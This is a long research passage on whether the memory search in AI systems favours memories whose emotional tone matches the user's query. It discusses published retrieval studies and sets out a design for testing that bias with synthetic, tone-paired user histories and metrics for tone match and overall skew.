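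#### A much smaller collection

One text can replace another in the results only if there are more relevant texts than places. With about 17,000 articles, there will usually be an article from the other side just below the cut-off. A personal history may hold far fewer texts on a subject.

Suppose a user has 12 messages about a job hunt, six happy and six unhappy, and all 12 score higher than anything else in the history. With k = 10, the search leaves out only two of them. Even if it ranked these messages purely by mood, a worried query would return six unhappy messages and four happy ones, and a cheerful query would return the reverse. The valence version of the lean score could differ by at most 0.4 between the two queries, compared with 2 for a user with a hundred such messages split evenly. With k = 3, all three results could be unhappy for one query and happy for the other, even with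 only 12 messages.

#### Subjects that come with a mood

The news collection had equal numbers of left and right articles on every story, but personal histories don't have this balance. If every message about a parent's illness is frightened, the scores might clearly reflect a match in tone, but a cheerful query couldn't retrieve a happier message about the illness because there wouldn't be one.

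A search can appear to match on tone when it is matching only on subject. *Stylistic Variation in an Information Retrieval Experiment*, a much older study, found that the texts a search returned differed in style from those it left out. It says the search may have been biased towards certain styles, but that it is more likely that "style and topic go hand in hand". If worried queries bring back worried messages in a real user's history, shared subjects could explain that too. A test can separate tone from subject only if each subject appears in both moods, so the paired design is worth copying for synthetic users.

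#### How large an effect to expect

The best place to look for an effect of mood is therefore a long-running subject with both happy and unhappy messages, and many more of them than a search returns. If mood had the same effect there as political lean had on the news searches, a distressed query would return one more unhappy memory and one fewer happy one than a cheerful query in about one of every four to nine searches. For someone who asked about the subject once a day, that would happen three to seven times a month.

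The political results show a far smaller difference than the invented example of 100 job-hunt messages, where a lead of 0.05 gave unhappy messages nine of the top ten places. If a cheerful query gave cheerful messages the same lead, the top ten would contain eight fewer unhappy messages. The political results make such a large difference seem unlikely for most users, but they don't rule it out, since messages about one job hunt may have much closer scores than news articles do.

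## What the other parts of a memory system do to emotional tone

Political lean made a small difference to the news searches, and mood may do the same to a search through memories. Other parts of a memory system determine what text the search compares, what query it uses and what besides similarity affects the ranking. Any of these parts could increase the difference, remove it or add a different bias.

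### Adding emotion to the search

Huang, Lan and colleagues (2024) designed the memory search in *Emotional RAG* to match on emotion. Their system plays characters from films, books and history, and stores each character's past dialogue as memories. They took the idea from mood-dependent memory in people, although a search that prefers memories with the same emotion as the query is closer to mood-congruent memory.

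The system turns each query and memory into an ordinary text embedding of 768 numbers. GPT-3.5 also scores each text from 1 to 10 for joy, acceptance, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation, and these eight scores form the text's emotion vector. To compare a query with a memory, the system calculates the distance between their embeddings and, separately, 1 minus the cosine similarity of their emotion vectors. Huang and colleagues tried adding the two results and multiplying them. They also tried finding the closest memories by meaning and then reordering those by emotion, and the reverse. The ten best memories went into the prompt.

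Matching on emotion vectors doesn't necessarily rank memories of the same valence higher. Suppose GPT-3.5 scores the message about feeling sick before an interview 8 for fear, the June message 8 for sadness and the April message 8 for joy, with 1 for every other emotion in each. The interview message then has the same cosine with June as with April, 22/71 or about 0.31, because nothing in the vector makes fear closer to sadness than to joy. If June also gets 4 for fear, its cosine rises to 0.59 and it ranks above April. The method therefore depends on the model detecting mixed feelings.

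To test the system, Huang and colleagues had the characters answer open-ended personality questionnaires. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the researchers compared the results with the personality types that visitors to a website had voted for. They used three language models and four combinations of questionnaire and character set, giving 12 comparisons between emotional and ordinary retrieval. Emotional retrieval increased the number of complete matches in eight comparisons, left it unchanged in two and reduced it in two. On the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types, matches rose from 11 to 15 of 32 characters with Qwen-72B, for example, but fell from 16 to 14 with GPT-3.5.

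### Do the gains mean that plain similarity misses tone?

These gains don't necessarily mean that ordinary embeddings are weak on tone. The emotion scores could help even if the original search already matched on tone, by giving tone more weight. They also come from a second, much larger model's reading of the text, which may improve the choice of memories for other reasons.

The plain search may also have performed worse than it needed to. The only embedding model Huang and colleagues name is a version of BGE for Chinese, but one of their three character sets consists of nine characters from an English dataset, including Beethoven and Hermione. Some of the largest relative gains were in that set, where one character changes the result by 11 percentage points.

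More importantly, a personality questionnaire measures the replies, not the tone of the memories retrieved to produce them. Huang and colleagues show two examples in which ordinary retrieval found a memory on the right subject but with the wrong feeling. They chose these examples to illustrate their method, so we can't tell how often this happened. They had the emotion scores needed to count how many of the ten retrieved memories shared the query's main emotion under each method, but they don't report that count.

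The survey *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that uses emotion vectors of 128 numbers and decides for each part of a query whether to search by meaning, emotion or both. This version raised the share of complete Myers-Briggs matches from 37.5 to 50 percent. That result is also about personality, so it leaves the same question open.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval directly in *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*. They stored 8,030 Reddit comments from GoEmotions and removed the expressed feelings from the searchable text. For 1,103 of the comments, a language model wrote a query asking the assistant to recall that experience. Embedding similarity ranked the right comment first for 71.6 percent of the queries. Adding emotion similarity raised this to 72.2 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Emotion similarity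 alone found the right comment for 4.4 percent of the queries.

The tiny gain doesn't show that the embeddings had already captured the emotion, because the queries asked about particular events and subject alone usually identified the answer. Many queries probably also expressed little feeling. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how they felt when they won their first award, which is a question about joy but not a joyful message. Even when Xie and colleagues searched by emotion alone, the top result had the right emotion only 28.7 percent of the time. A message from someone who is upset would contain much more emotion for a search to match.

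### Recency, importance and relevance

Many memory systems add other scores to similarity without setting out to match emotions. The best-known formula comes from Generative Agents, a simulated town that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which language models play the residents. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives it as

score = recency + importance + relevance

and says that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings. Importance is a language model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how poignant the memory is. Recency falls exponentially with age. The system puts the three on a common scale, and in the released code they have equal weight.

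*GATSim* (2025), a simulation of urban travel with a similar memory system, computes recency as λᵗ, where t is the memory's age. With λ = 0.99 and age in days, a memory from 20 days ago scores 0.82 and one from 80 days ago scores 0.45. The table applies this formula to the two interviews, with invented figures for relevance and importance.

| Query and memory | Relevance | Importance | Recency | Total |
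|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried query, April interview | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| Worried query, June interview | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 2.46 |
| Cheerful query, April interview | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.99 |
| Cheerful query, June interview | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 2.42 |

With relevance alone, the worried query would retrieve the June memory and the cheerful query would retrieve the April one. When the other two scores are added, the June memory ranks first for both queries. Its lead is 0.51 for the worried query and 0.43 for the cheerful one.

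Recency and importance can't change the tone match itself, because neither depends on the query. Call their combined contribution b(m) for a memory m. The unhappy memory's lead over the happy one is then

s(q, m−) − s(q, m+) + b(m−) − b(m+)

and the last two terms are the same for the worried and the cheerful query. Subtracting one lead from the other removes them. They remain in the average of the two leads, however, so they add to the overall valence skew. If that skew is large enough, the query's tone no longer affects which memory comes first.

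In ordinary use, a preference for recent memories can easily look like a tone match. A bad mood may last for days, so someone who writes in distress today is likely to have written in distress last week, and the preference will bring those messages back. It would also bring them back if today's message were cheerful. For someone who has just recovered from a bad few months, the same preference favours happier memories.

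Putting the scores on a common scale can also change how much tone matters. Suppose the system rescales relevance so that the least similar memory in the history gets 0 and the most similar gets 1. If the original similarities run from 0.5 to 0.7, a lead of 0.02 becomes 0.10. If they run from 0.1 to 0.7, the same lead becomes 0.03. Tone could count for more when a user's whole history is about one subject, since the similarities would be close together.

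### An agent that remembers bad experiences better

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe the original Generative Agents memory as effectively "valence-blind". They say that an agent will retrieve criticism and praise with equal priority if the two memories are equally recent, relevant and important.

Valence could still affect retrieval through relevance and importance. Relevance is the cosine similarity of embeddings, which can respond to tone. A language model rates importance, and it may well rate "I walked home miserable" as more poignant than "I walked home delighted", or the reverse. The book compares importance to arousal, and the model may rate bad experiences as more intense than good ones. The formula has no separate term for valence, so "valence-blind" describes its design fairly well, but may not describe what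 the system retrieves. A simple check is to have the model rate the importance of both versions of many tone pairs. If the positive or the negative versions consistently got higher ratings, the original design would already have an overall valence skew.

One exercise in the textbook adds an explicit preference for negative memories. It simulates a café with two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, who have matching personalities and a moody manager. Maeve has the standard memory. Dolores's memory adds a fourth term to the score, which is the strength of a memory's valence on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by 1.5 if the valence is negative. A compliment with a strength of 0.8 gains 0.8, and an equally strong insult gains 1.2. If the other terms run from 0 to 1, a memory can gain up to 1.5 for being negative but at most 1 for being relevant.

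This term depends only on the memory, so it skews the results overall but leaves the tone match unchanged. Dolores would get extra bad memories on good and bad days alike.

The description also mixes two designs. In the text, Dolores's negative memories receive higher importance when she stores them, while the formula adds a separate valence term when she retrieves them. Higher importance at storage would also make those memories more likely to trigger reflections, in which the agent draws general conclusions from its experiences and stores them as new memories. A change at retrieval would affect reflections only indirectly. The chapter says that the change can produce measurable shifts in behaviour but reports no figures.

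### Newer memories for emotional events

*PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores two records of each significant event, one factual and one emotional. Each emotional record has a salience score from 0 to 1 for its emotional significance. The search finds the 30 emotional records closest in meaning to the situation, then keeps the ten with the highest salience.

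Amanlou and colleagues tested this on three invented conflicts: an unpaid electricity bill, a stolen idea at work and a friend who shared a secret. Each had 36 emotional records, ten of which they marked in advance as critical. Ranking by salience retrieved 9.3 of the ten on average, compared with 5.0 for similarity alone.

The test gave salience a large advantage. Similarity excluded only six of the 36 records in the first stage, so the final selection depended mostly on salience. The system found nearly all the critical records, so they must have had some of the highest salience scores. Ten records picked at random would include 2.8 critical ones on average, and similarity alone found almost twice as many. Similarity may have done this well because the critical records concerned the subject of the conflict as well as things like guilt and fear of abandonment.

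Salience doesn't distinguish pleasant from unpleasant, so this design would favour a wedding as much as a bereavement. If users write about strong feelings mostly when those feelings are bad, it would still return mostly unhappy memories. Retrieving more emotional memories didn't clearly change the quality of the replies. Five people rated the replies without knowing which system had written them, and the differences between systems were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

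*Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a company report, describes "Emotion Memory Units", which store feelings from text, speech and images together with their context. The system uses these units to interpret a person's current emotion, and its main tests measure emotion recognition. A system like this could match strongly on tone or not at all, depending on how it searches the units.

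### When the model writes the search query

In many systems, a language model reads the user's message and writes a separate query for the search. If that query is neutral, such as "past job interviews", the search can't match on the message's tone.

The model could also make the feeling more prominent. It might reasonably turn the worried message into the query "interview anxiety", in which the feeling is half the query instead of a few words in a longer sentence. The cheerful version might become "interview success". The results for these two queries would probably differ more than the results for the original messages.

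Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, measured how rewriting affects retrievers' preferences for short documents, exact wording, early answers and repeated names. They used pairs of documents that contain the same answer but differ in one of these features. For each feature, the study calculated the difference in score between the two documents in 200 pairs, and then a t-statistic, which is

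t = average difference / (standard deviation / √200)

When a language model rewrote the queries, the average size of t across six retrievers and the four features fell by 54 percent, from 8.72 to 4.02.

The retrievers hadn't necessarily become less biased, though. Noisier scores have a larger standard deviation, which lowers t even if the average preference stays the same. For example, if the average preference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.06, t is 4.7. If rewriting doubles the standard deviation, t falls to 2.4 even though the average preference is still 0.02. Goyal and colleagues concluded that something like this had happened. After rewriting, the scores were more closely correlated with the position of the answer and the amount of repetition, even though t had fallen for both. If a study found a less significant tone match after rewriting, readers would need the average as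 well to tell whether the preference had weakened or the scores had only become noisier.

Another method, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary document that answers the query, then searches for real documents similar to it. In a memory search, the imaginary document would be a past message. For the worried user, the model might well write something like "My last interview went badly and I was upset for days". This would add an unhappy event to a query that contained only an unhappy feeling, and would probably make the search favour June even more. HyDE reduced the average t by only 20 percent, but it worked better than simple rewriting when several of the biases acted together. None of these tests concerned emotion, so the effect on tone is a guess based on how the method works.

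Goyal and colleagues also distinguish biases that arise when a retriever compares a query with a document from those already present in the document's embedding. Rewriting the query can reduce the first kind more than the second. By the same reasoning, a neutral query can keep the search from matching on tone, but it can't correct an overall skew toward positive or negative memories that comes from the memories' embeddings.

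A system may also have a language model refine the query using the memories from a first search, then search again. Zeng and colleagues call this iterative retrieval. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, it raised the score for answers based on chunks of text from 40.6 with a single search to 45.1. But it could also reinforce a small initial bias. If the first search returns the June interview, the refined query may mention freezing or crying, and the second search would then favour other messages that mention them.

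### What a summary leaves out

Many systems summarise chats or extract facts from them before storing them, so the search can compare only the resulting text. This step can remove emotion. Xie and colleagues, for example, told a language model to remove emotion and subjective judgement from their stored memories and keep only the facts. The example in their instructions turns a message from someone "absolutely furious" about a neighbour's loud music into "My neighbor has been playing music since 2 AM. I can't sleep."

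The fury and the word "loud" are gone, but most readers would still recognise a bad night. Removing a text's tone doesn't remove the unpleasantness of what happened, and the results suggest that this unpleasantness can still affect the search. When embedding similarity ranked the wrong memory first, that memory had the same emotion label as the right one in 107 of 313 cases, or 34 percent. If the study's 11 emotions were equally common, a random memory would match about 9 percent of the time. Some emotions were probably much more common than others, which would raise that figure, and the extraction may have left in some expressions of feeling. But part of the match probably came from subjects that tend to go with a particular emotion.

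Summarisers may lose emotion even though most aren't instructed to delete it. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes a system that dropped the word "trans" when it turned a conversation into facts. "Miserable" in "I walked home miserable" could disappear just as easily, since it is also a single descriptive word. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that even a summary written by a language model loses specific details from the original text. Its main tests use factual questions, so they don't show whether feelings survive better or worse than names and dates.

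*MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta, on long conversations with labelled emotions. The systems had to extract emotions, update them, answer questions about past feelings and notice contradictions. None scored above 45 percent overall. This suggests that current systems are bad at keeping track of feelings, although the overall score also includes errors that have nothing to do with storage.

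A summary can also strengthen tone. "The user felt humiliated after an interview in June" is shorter than most accounts of an interview, and more of it is about feeling. If the system writes such summaries for both good and bad events, a search with a worried query may separate the two more clearly than it would using the original messages. If it writes them mainly for bad events, the stored memories will skew negative overall.

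General conclusions could have a wider effect than summaries of single events. An agent that reflects on the user's bad week might store "The user struggles with interviews", which could be a good match for any later question about interviews, whether the question is cheerful or not. The memory of the happy interview in April would then have to compete with both that general statement and the June message.

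Some systems search summaries but give the language model the original text. Zeng and colleagues tested a version in which the retrieved memories serve only to locate their source documents. A summary such as "The user had a job interview in June" would keep the misery from affecting the search, but the original text would still be in the prompt, so the model could respond to every detail of the cry on the bus.

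Xie and colleagues found some evidence that giving a model emotional information affects its reply. When they gave a small language model only the factual memory, 23 percent of its answers expressed the emotion of the original comment, according to a classifier. Adding the name of an emotion raised this to 29 percent, though the named emotion was sometimes wrong. Both figures are averages over five search methods, one of which rarely found the right memory. A larger model might respond more strongly.

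### Word matching and reranking

GATSim scores memories by shared keywords as well as by embeddings. If half of a combined score comes from a measure that scores both memories in a tone pair equally, the lead from matching tone is halved, but the ranking may not change. When two memories share the same words with the query, as the April and June interviews do, the one with the higher embedding score still ranks first, however small its lead.

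Word matching can also match on tone when people repeat themselves. In Tang and colleagues' political searches, BM25's results moved further towards the asker's side than those of four of the five dense retrievers. Adding word matching therefore doesn't reliably make results neutral, particularly for a user who often repeats the same few complaints.

A reranker reorders the memories that the first search found. In the version that Zeng and colleagues tested, a language model does this by judging how relevant each memory is to the query. The reranker can't recover a memory that the first search missed. But if the first search returns 20 memories for a query about job interviews, and the history contains only 12 on that subject, all 12 will probably be among them. The reranker alone then determines which five reach the prompt, so any tone match in the similarity scores would no longer matter.

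The reranker may also favour memories that match the query's tone, since it processes the worried or cheerful query alongside each memory. For someone who feels sick with nerves, it could reasonably rank the message about freezing higher because it is more relevant, or the April interview higher because it is more encouraging. Zeng and colleagues found that reranking usually improved answers a little, but they didn't measure the tone of the memories it chose. The reranker's instructions probably matter a great deal, because asking for "relevant" memories could favour a different interview than asking for "helpful" ones.

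### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose too little about their searches for anyone to predict the combined effect of these steps. Neither company explains on its help page how its assistant ranks past chats. If Claude ranks them only by words, a tone match would have to come from shared vocabulary or from a query that Claude wrote with the user's feelings in mind.

Tone could also affect whether a search happens, since ChatGPT looks through the user's history only when this is likely to improve the response. A worried message about an interview might lead to a search for earlier messages about interviews, while a cheerful one might get "Good luck!" without a search. The two replies would then draw on different memories even if the search ignored tone.

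If the picture of the user that ChatGPT builds in the background emphasises setbacks, it could influence replies to worried and cheerful messages equally, even when no memory search runs. Changing the embedding model might do nothing to fix that skew.

For any closed assistant, including Google's Gemini, knowing the embedding model would only partly show whether memory search matches on emotional tone. Two products could use the same model and behave differently if one searched the user's own words and the other searched neutral summaries with a neutral query. An outside tester can't examine those steps separately and has to judge from the memories that appear in the replies.

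## Building synthetic users with mixed-tone histories

A tester who can see only an assistant's replies needs to know exactly what is in the user's history. Real histories are private, and bad moods and bad events tend to occur together in them, so it is more practical to invent a user and write the history. Several chat memory benchmarks already have invented users. Their methods are worth borrowing, but none of the benchmarks appears to give a user both happy and unhappy chats that contain the same facts.

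### How memory benchmarks invent their users

Maharana, Lee and colleagues built LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, by having language models play both speakers (*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, 2024). Each speaker had a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events, and the two chatted over as many as 35 sessions. Human annotators then edited the conversations for consistency. However, the speakers talk like friends rather than like a user and an assistant.

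Wu and colleagues built the histories in LongMemEval around single facts. They listed 164 user attributes in five categories, including belongings and life events, and wrote facts for an assistant to remember. A language model played the user and revealed each fact indirectly, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The researchers edited these chats, mixed them with unrelated ones and gave each a date.

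*EngramaBench* (2026) has five personas, with 20 conversations and 30 questions each. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) extends LoCoMo with questions that depend on a person's situation, goals or values, which the person may never have stated outright. In all four benchmarks, the tone of a chat seems to be whatever the language model happened to write.

Benchmarks for emotional support focus more on feelings. For *ES-MemEval*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) invented 18 support seekers. They started from short support conversations between real people, used GPT-4o to extend these into timelines of about 25 events, and generated further sessions from the timelines. The average user has 22 sessions over 448 days, and the generated sessions are labeled by emotion and topic. A tester could look for a happy and an unhappy session on the same topic, but they would describe different events. Happy sessions may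 also be scarce, since these users come for support.

*ENPMR-Bench* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests which memory an assistant retrieves for someone in distress. Each invented person has ten life themes, with memories of relationships, strengths and weaknesses, goals and proud moments. Each dialogue has one intended memory, whose type depends on what the person lacks. For example, someone who feels inferior should get a memory of a proud moment or a relationship. Four embedding models ranked the intended memory first in only 6.3 to 9.5 percent of dialogues.

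Fu and colleagues don't report the tone of the retrieved memories, so this doesn't show that the models returned unhappy ones instead. Several memories may have suited a dialogue equally well. Type and tone also overlap in this benchmark, because proud moments are always positive.

Two other benchmarks test whether a system understands feelings. For *A-MBER*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote repeated sessions between a student and a counsellor, in which a polite or neutral reply may hide disappointment that only the earlier sessions explain. Liu and colleagues labelled the emotion of every turn in histories of more than 2,000 turns. *ETAMem* (2026) also lists CloneMem, which tests how well systems keep and retrieve personal experiences and opinions. Emotion labels record the tone of a chat but don't separate it from the events. To separate them, the tester has to decide the tone before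 writing the chat.

### Topics that can go either way

The first step is to choose topics from everyday events that can go well or badly, such as job interviews, driving lessons, choir rehearsals, dinners for friends and phone calls with a sister. Funerals and promotions don't qualify, because most people would find a happy funeral or an unhappy promotion odd. A tester can ask a few people how they would expect each event to go, and drop the topic if nearly all of them give the same answer. This excludes serious illness and grief, which may matter most to distressed users, so the results may not carry over to them.

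For each topic, the tester writes down the facts of one occasion, then makes a tone pair by adding an unhappy feeling to one version and a happy feeling to the other. The two versions can't both go into one user's history, because a person wouldn't normally feel both miserable and delighted about the same interview. Liu and colleagues describe three ways for a memory system to handle such a conflict: overwrite the old memory, tag it or keep both. If the system overwrote the unhappy chat, no search could return it.

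Each synthetic user needs chats about two occasions per topic, with different dates and minor details. The tester writes each occasion in both tones, then divides the four texts for each topic between two users.

### One user and her twin

The two users, Helen and Joan, have the same age, job and interests, and their chats cover the same 20 topics. The table shows Helen's two chats about job interviews and the three queries on that topic.

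| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Library interview, 3 March (unhappy) | "I had an interview at a library this morning. It lasted fifty minutes, two people asked the questions, and there was a short spelling test. They will ring by Friday. I came home on the bus miserable, I feel ashamed of myself, and I'm scared about the call." |
| Museum interview, 10 March (happy) | "I had an interview at a museum this morning. It lasted forty minutes, three people asked the questions, and there was a short filing test. They will ring by Thursday. I came home on the tram delighted, I feel proud of myself, and I'm excited about the call." |
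| Negative query, 14 April | "I have another interview tomorrow and I feel sick about it. What should I remember from the earlier ones?" |
| Neutral query, 14 April | "I have another interview tomorrow and I am preparing for it. What should I remember from the earlier ones?" |
| Positive query, 14 April | "I have another interview tomorrow and I feel great about it. What should I remember from the earlier ones?" |

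Both chats are 48 words long, and all three queries are 19. Each query ends with a question to give the assistant a reason to search, because products like ChatGPT don't search for every message. The wording is "the earlier ones" because "last time" would favour the museum.

Like Helen, Joan had an interview at a library on 3 March and one at a museum on 10 March, but her feelings about them were swapped. She came home from the library delighted, proud and excited, and from the museum miserable, ashamed and scared. The rest of the wording is the same as in Helen's chats.

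If we had only Helen's history and the museum chat scored higher in the search, the cause could be its happy tone, its later date or some detail such as the filing test. Suppose that an unhappy tone raises a chat's score by 0.03 compared with a happy one, and that the museum chat gains 0.05 from its date and details (both figures are invented). Helen's unhappy chat is the library one, so its lead over her happy chat is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02. Joan's unhappy chat is the museum one, so its lead is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. The two leads average 0.03, which is the effect of tone alone.

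Recency alone could give the newer chat an advantage of about 0.05. With the formula from GATSim, the traffic simulation, and a decay factor of 0.99 per day, the museum chat has a recency score of 0.703 on 14 April and the library chat 0.656. The two chats should be dated close together, because a much longer interval could put the newer one first for both women, whatever the query.

Helen has 40 chats, one happy and one unhappy on each of the 20 topics. The unhappy chat comes first on ten topics and second on the other ten, so her mood doesn't improve or worsen over time. With three queries per topic, the tester has 60 queries for Helen and the same 60 for Joan. This is a factorial design, meaning that every combination of query tone, chat tone and occasion occurs. Each topic has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, six from each twin.

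The tester should run each query on a fresh copy of the history. Otherwise the assistant may store the queries, and by the last query the history could hold 59 extra messages on the same topics, about a third of them written in a worried tone.

The assistant's replies can also affect a chat's tone if the system embeds them together with the user's messages. For example, "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" makes an unhappy chat more negative. A tester who controls the system can use the same reply in every chat, such as "Thanks, I've made a note of that." A commercial assistant writes its own replies, so the tester should save them and have raters judge the tone of the whole chat.

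Commercial products also take more work to test. Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Coze, another assistant with memory, in August 2024. Annotators had to type every message by hand, and each history had only three to six sessions. Helen and Joan have 80 chats between them, so a tester who has to enter them by hand might start with five topics instead of 20.

### Users whose histories are mostly unhappy

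Helen has only two chats about interviews, so a search that returns ten memories will probably return both. Testing a larger search requires users with fewer topics and more chats, such as four topics with ten chats each. One such user has five unhappy chats on every topic, and another has seven, so 28 of her 40 chats (70 percent) are unhappy.

The mostly unhappy user can show whether results skew unhappy because of her history or because of the search. The table gives the average number of unhappy chats when a search returns five of her ten chats about interviews. The first row follows from the proportions in her history, and the other figures are invented.

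| How the search treats tone | Worried query | Cheerful query |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Always prefers unhappy chats | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Prefers chats that match the query | 4.0 | 3.0 |

For the user with five unhappy chats per topic, a search that ignores tone would return 2.5.

A twin with every feeling swapped doesn't work for the mostly unhappy user, because the twin's history would be only 30 percent negative. The tester can instead make ten copies of the history and vary which three of the ten occasions on each topic are happy, so that every occasion is happy in three copies and unhappy in seven. Across the copies, every date and detail then has the same mix of tones.

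### Checking tone, relevance and wording

Raters who don't know the purpose of the test should confirm the tone of each text. Each rater sees only one version of an occasion and scores the feeling the writer expresses, because seeing both versions would reveal the intended tone. The raters should also list what happened. If they report different events for the happy and unhappy versions, the tester rewrites the text. Even so, most readers will guess that Helen's library interview went badly, and no wording can entirely prevent that.

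A classifier can replace some of the raters if it is independent of the embedding model under test. A probe trained on that model's own embeddings would keep only the texts whose tone the model represents clearly, so the test would overstate how much the model matches on tone. In *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) used separate models trained on labelled tweets to detect emotion and sentiment in chats. A tester could also require two classifiers to agree, as Tang and colleagues did for their Reddit questions, although they lost nearly a quarter of the posts that way.

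Agreement between raters can look better than it is when nearly every answer is the same. Fu and colleagues had two annotators mark generated dialogues as correct or not. The average mark was 0.93 out of 1, and the annotators agreed 85 percent of the time. But two people who each said yes at random 93 percent of the time would agree in 0.93² + 0.07², or about 87 percent, of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

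κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it would be slightly below 0. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they compared GPT-4o's ratings of dialogues with people's. In one comparison, the ratings were identical 87 percent of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.19 because people had given nearly every dialogue the top rating.

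This is less of a problem for tone. If half the texts are happy and half unhappy, chance agreement is 50 percent, and raters who agree 90 percent of the time have a kappa of 0.8. The problem matters more in the next check, where raters judge whether Helen's two interview chats are equally relevant to the query. Most pairs should pass, so the tester needs to mix in some that should fail, such as an interview chat paired with a chat about a choir rehearsal, to catch raters who approve pairs without reading carefully.

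Raters should judge relevance using the neutral query, because the worried one could lead them to consider which memory would comfort Helen. This check is only meant to compare how useful the facts in the two chats are.

The tester should also record how many words each query shares with each chat, most simply as a BM25 score. In the interview example, BM25 gives the library and museum chats identical scores for all three queries, because both chats contain the same query words equally often. The scores will differ on some topics, and the tester can then check whether any tone match comes mainly from those topics. Unlike the vocabulary control in the political experiment, this score shows whether a query's words occur in a particular chat.

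### Chats that people really wrote

Helen's chats are arguably too tidy. Real people rarely report the length of an interview, the number of interviewers and then three feelings in a row. Language models also write chats with similar faults, some of which Lee and colleagues measured. They had ten Americans aged 18 to 25 chat in pairs for about three weeks, and compared these chats with LoCoMo's generated conversations.

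They calculated how varied each speaker's sentiment was with the formula

diversity = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the proportion of the speaker's messages that are positive, neutral or negative. A speaker with equal proportions scores 1.58, and one whose messages are 80 percent positive and 10 percent each neutral and negative scores 0.92. The real speakers had more varied sentiment than the generated ones, and differed more from one another. The generated speakers were mostly positive and showed too much empathy, even on unhappy subjects.

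The comparison is a limited guide to chats with an assistant, because the participants were writing to each other and had been told to be friendly and send at least 50 messages a day. LoCoMo's conversations also date from 2024, and newer language models may write more varied ones. In Helen's case, the tester sets the mix of tones, so a model's tendency to write cheerful chats wouldn't change it.

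Helen's neat writing is harder to defend. Lee and colleagues found typing errors, slang and abbreviations in the real chats, and people sent an average of 2.3 messages in a row before the other person replied. Someone might write "had the interview", then "ugh", then "never again". If a system embeds each message separately, a search for interviews may miss "ugh" because it expresses a feeling without mentioning the interview. Testing with neat messages could therefore overestimate how often tone affects a search. It could also underestimate the effect, because Helen's feelings take up only a few words in a long list of facts.

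Asking several people to write the chats from a list of facts and a feeling would make them less uniform, but they would still be invented. It would be better to add a set of real chats from people who agree to share their assistant chat histories. Raters label the topic and tone of each message. The tester then uses later messages as queries and checks whether unhappy queries retrieve more unhappy memories than happy queries on the same topic do.

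Lee and colleagues had their participants sign release forms before the study, but a donated history also mentions people who never consented, such as a mother, a manager or a friend, so the tester should change details that identify them. Donors should be able to remove chats before sharing and withdraw later. Chen and colleagues used invented users partly to avoid the privacy risks of real counselling data.

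Publishing the data is a further risk. Tang and colleagues released identifiers for their Reddit posts instead of the text, so that posts people later deleted wouldn't stay in circulation. They did release embeddings of the post titles, which they note are encodings of the text. Private chats have no public identifiers, so a tester may be able to publish only scores and labels, and should keep the embeddings as private as the messages.

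The real chats can show how large a difference users encounter, but not whether tone causes it. The donors have no twins, their moods may last for weeks, and their unhappy messages mostly describe worse events. Tang and colleagues had the same problem with their health questions. For five of the six retrievers, the gap between questions in African American Language and in mainstream American English was larger for real questions than for paired ones. But the words that best distinguished the two groups of real questions included "periods" and "baby", which reflect topic rather than dialect.

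People may also remove their most distressed chats before donating their histories, and those chats are among the most important to include. If the real chats show a large difference and the tone pairs show none, the most likely cause is that unhappy messages describe different events from happy ones. If only the tone pairs show a difference, the search may respond to tone but rarely have both a happy and an unhappy memory of the same subject to choose from.

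## Measuring valence bias in what the assistant retrieves

The tester sends the negative and positive versions of each query to identical copies of a synthetic user's history and records which chats come back. The tester chose the tone of every chat, so the unhappy ones are easy to count. The negative share of a result is the fraction of its top k chats that are unhappy.

### Two numbers from the retrieved lists

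Let N⁻ be the average negative share after negative queries, N⁺ the average after positive queries, and H the negative share of the history. Then

tone match = N⁻ − N⁺

overall valence skew = (N⁻ + N⁺)/2 − H

This tone match is the retrieved-list counterpart of the pairwise formula for similarity scores. The two are on different scales, so testers should state which one they report.

Take users with four topics and ten chats on each, half of them unhappy, and a search that returns five chats. Suppose, with invented figures, that negative queries return 3.4 unhappy chats on average and positive queries 2.6. The negative shares are 0.68 and 0.52, so

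tone match = 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16

overall valence skew = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

A worried query therefore returns 0.8 more unhappy chats than a cheerful one. Averaged over both moods, the search also returns 0.5 more unhappy chats than a random selection from the history would.

Subtracting the share in the history follows the method in *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017), a study of Twitter's search engine. They scored the political lean of tweets for 25 queries during the 2016 US primaries. The input bias was the average lean of all tweets that matched a query, and the ranking bias was the lean of the ranked results minus the input bias. The matching tweets favoured the Democrats on average, and the ranking changed the size of that lean and sometimes reversed it. The results alone would not have shown how much of the lean came from the ranking.

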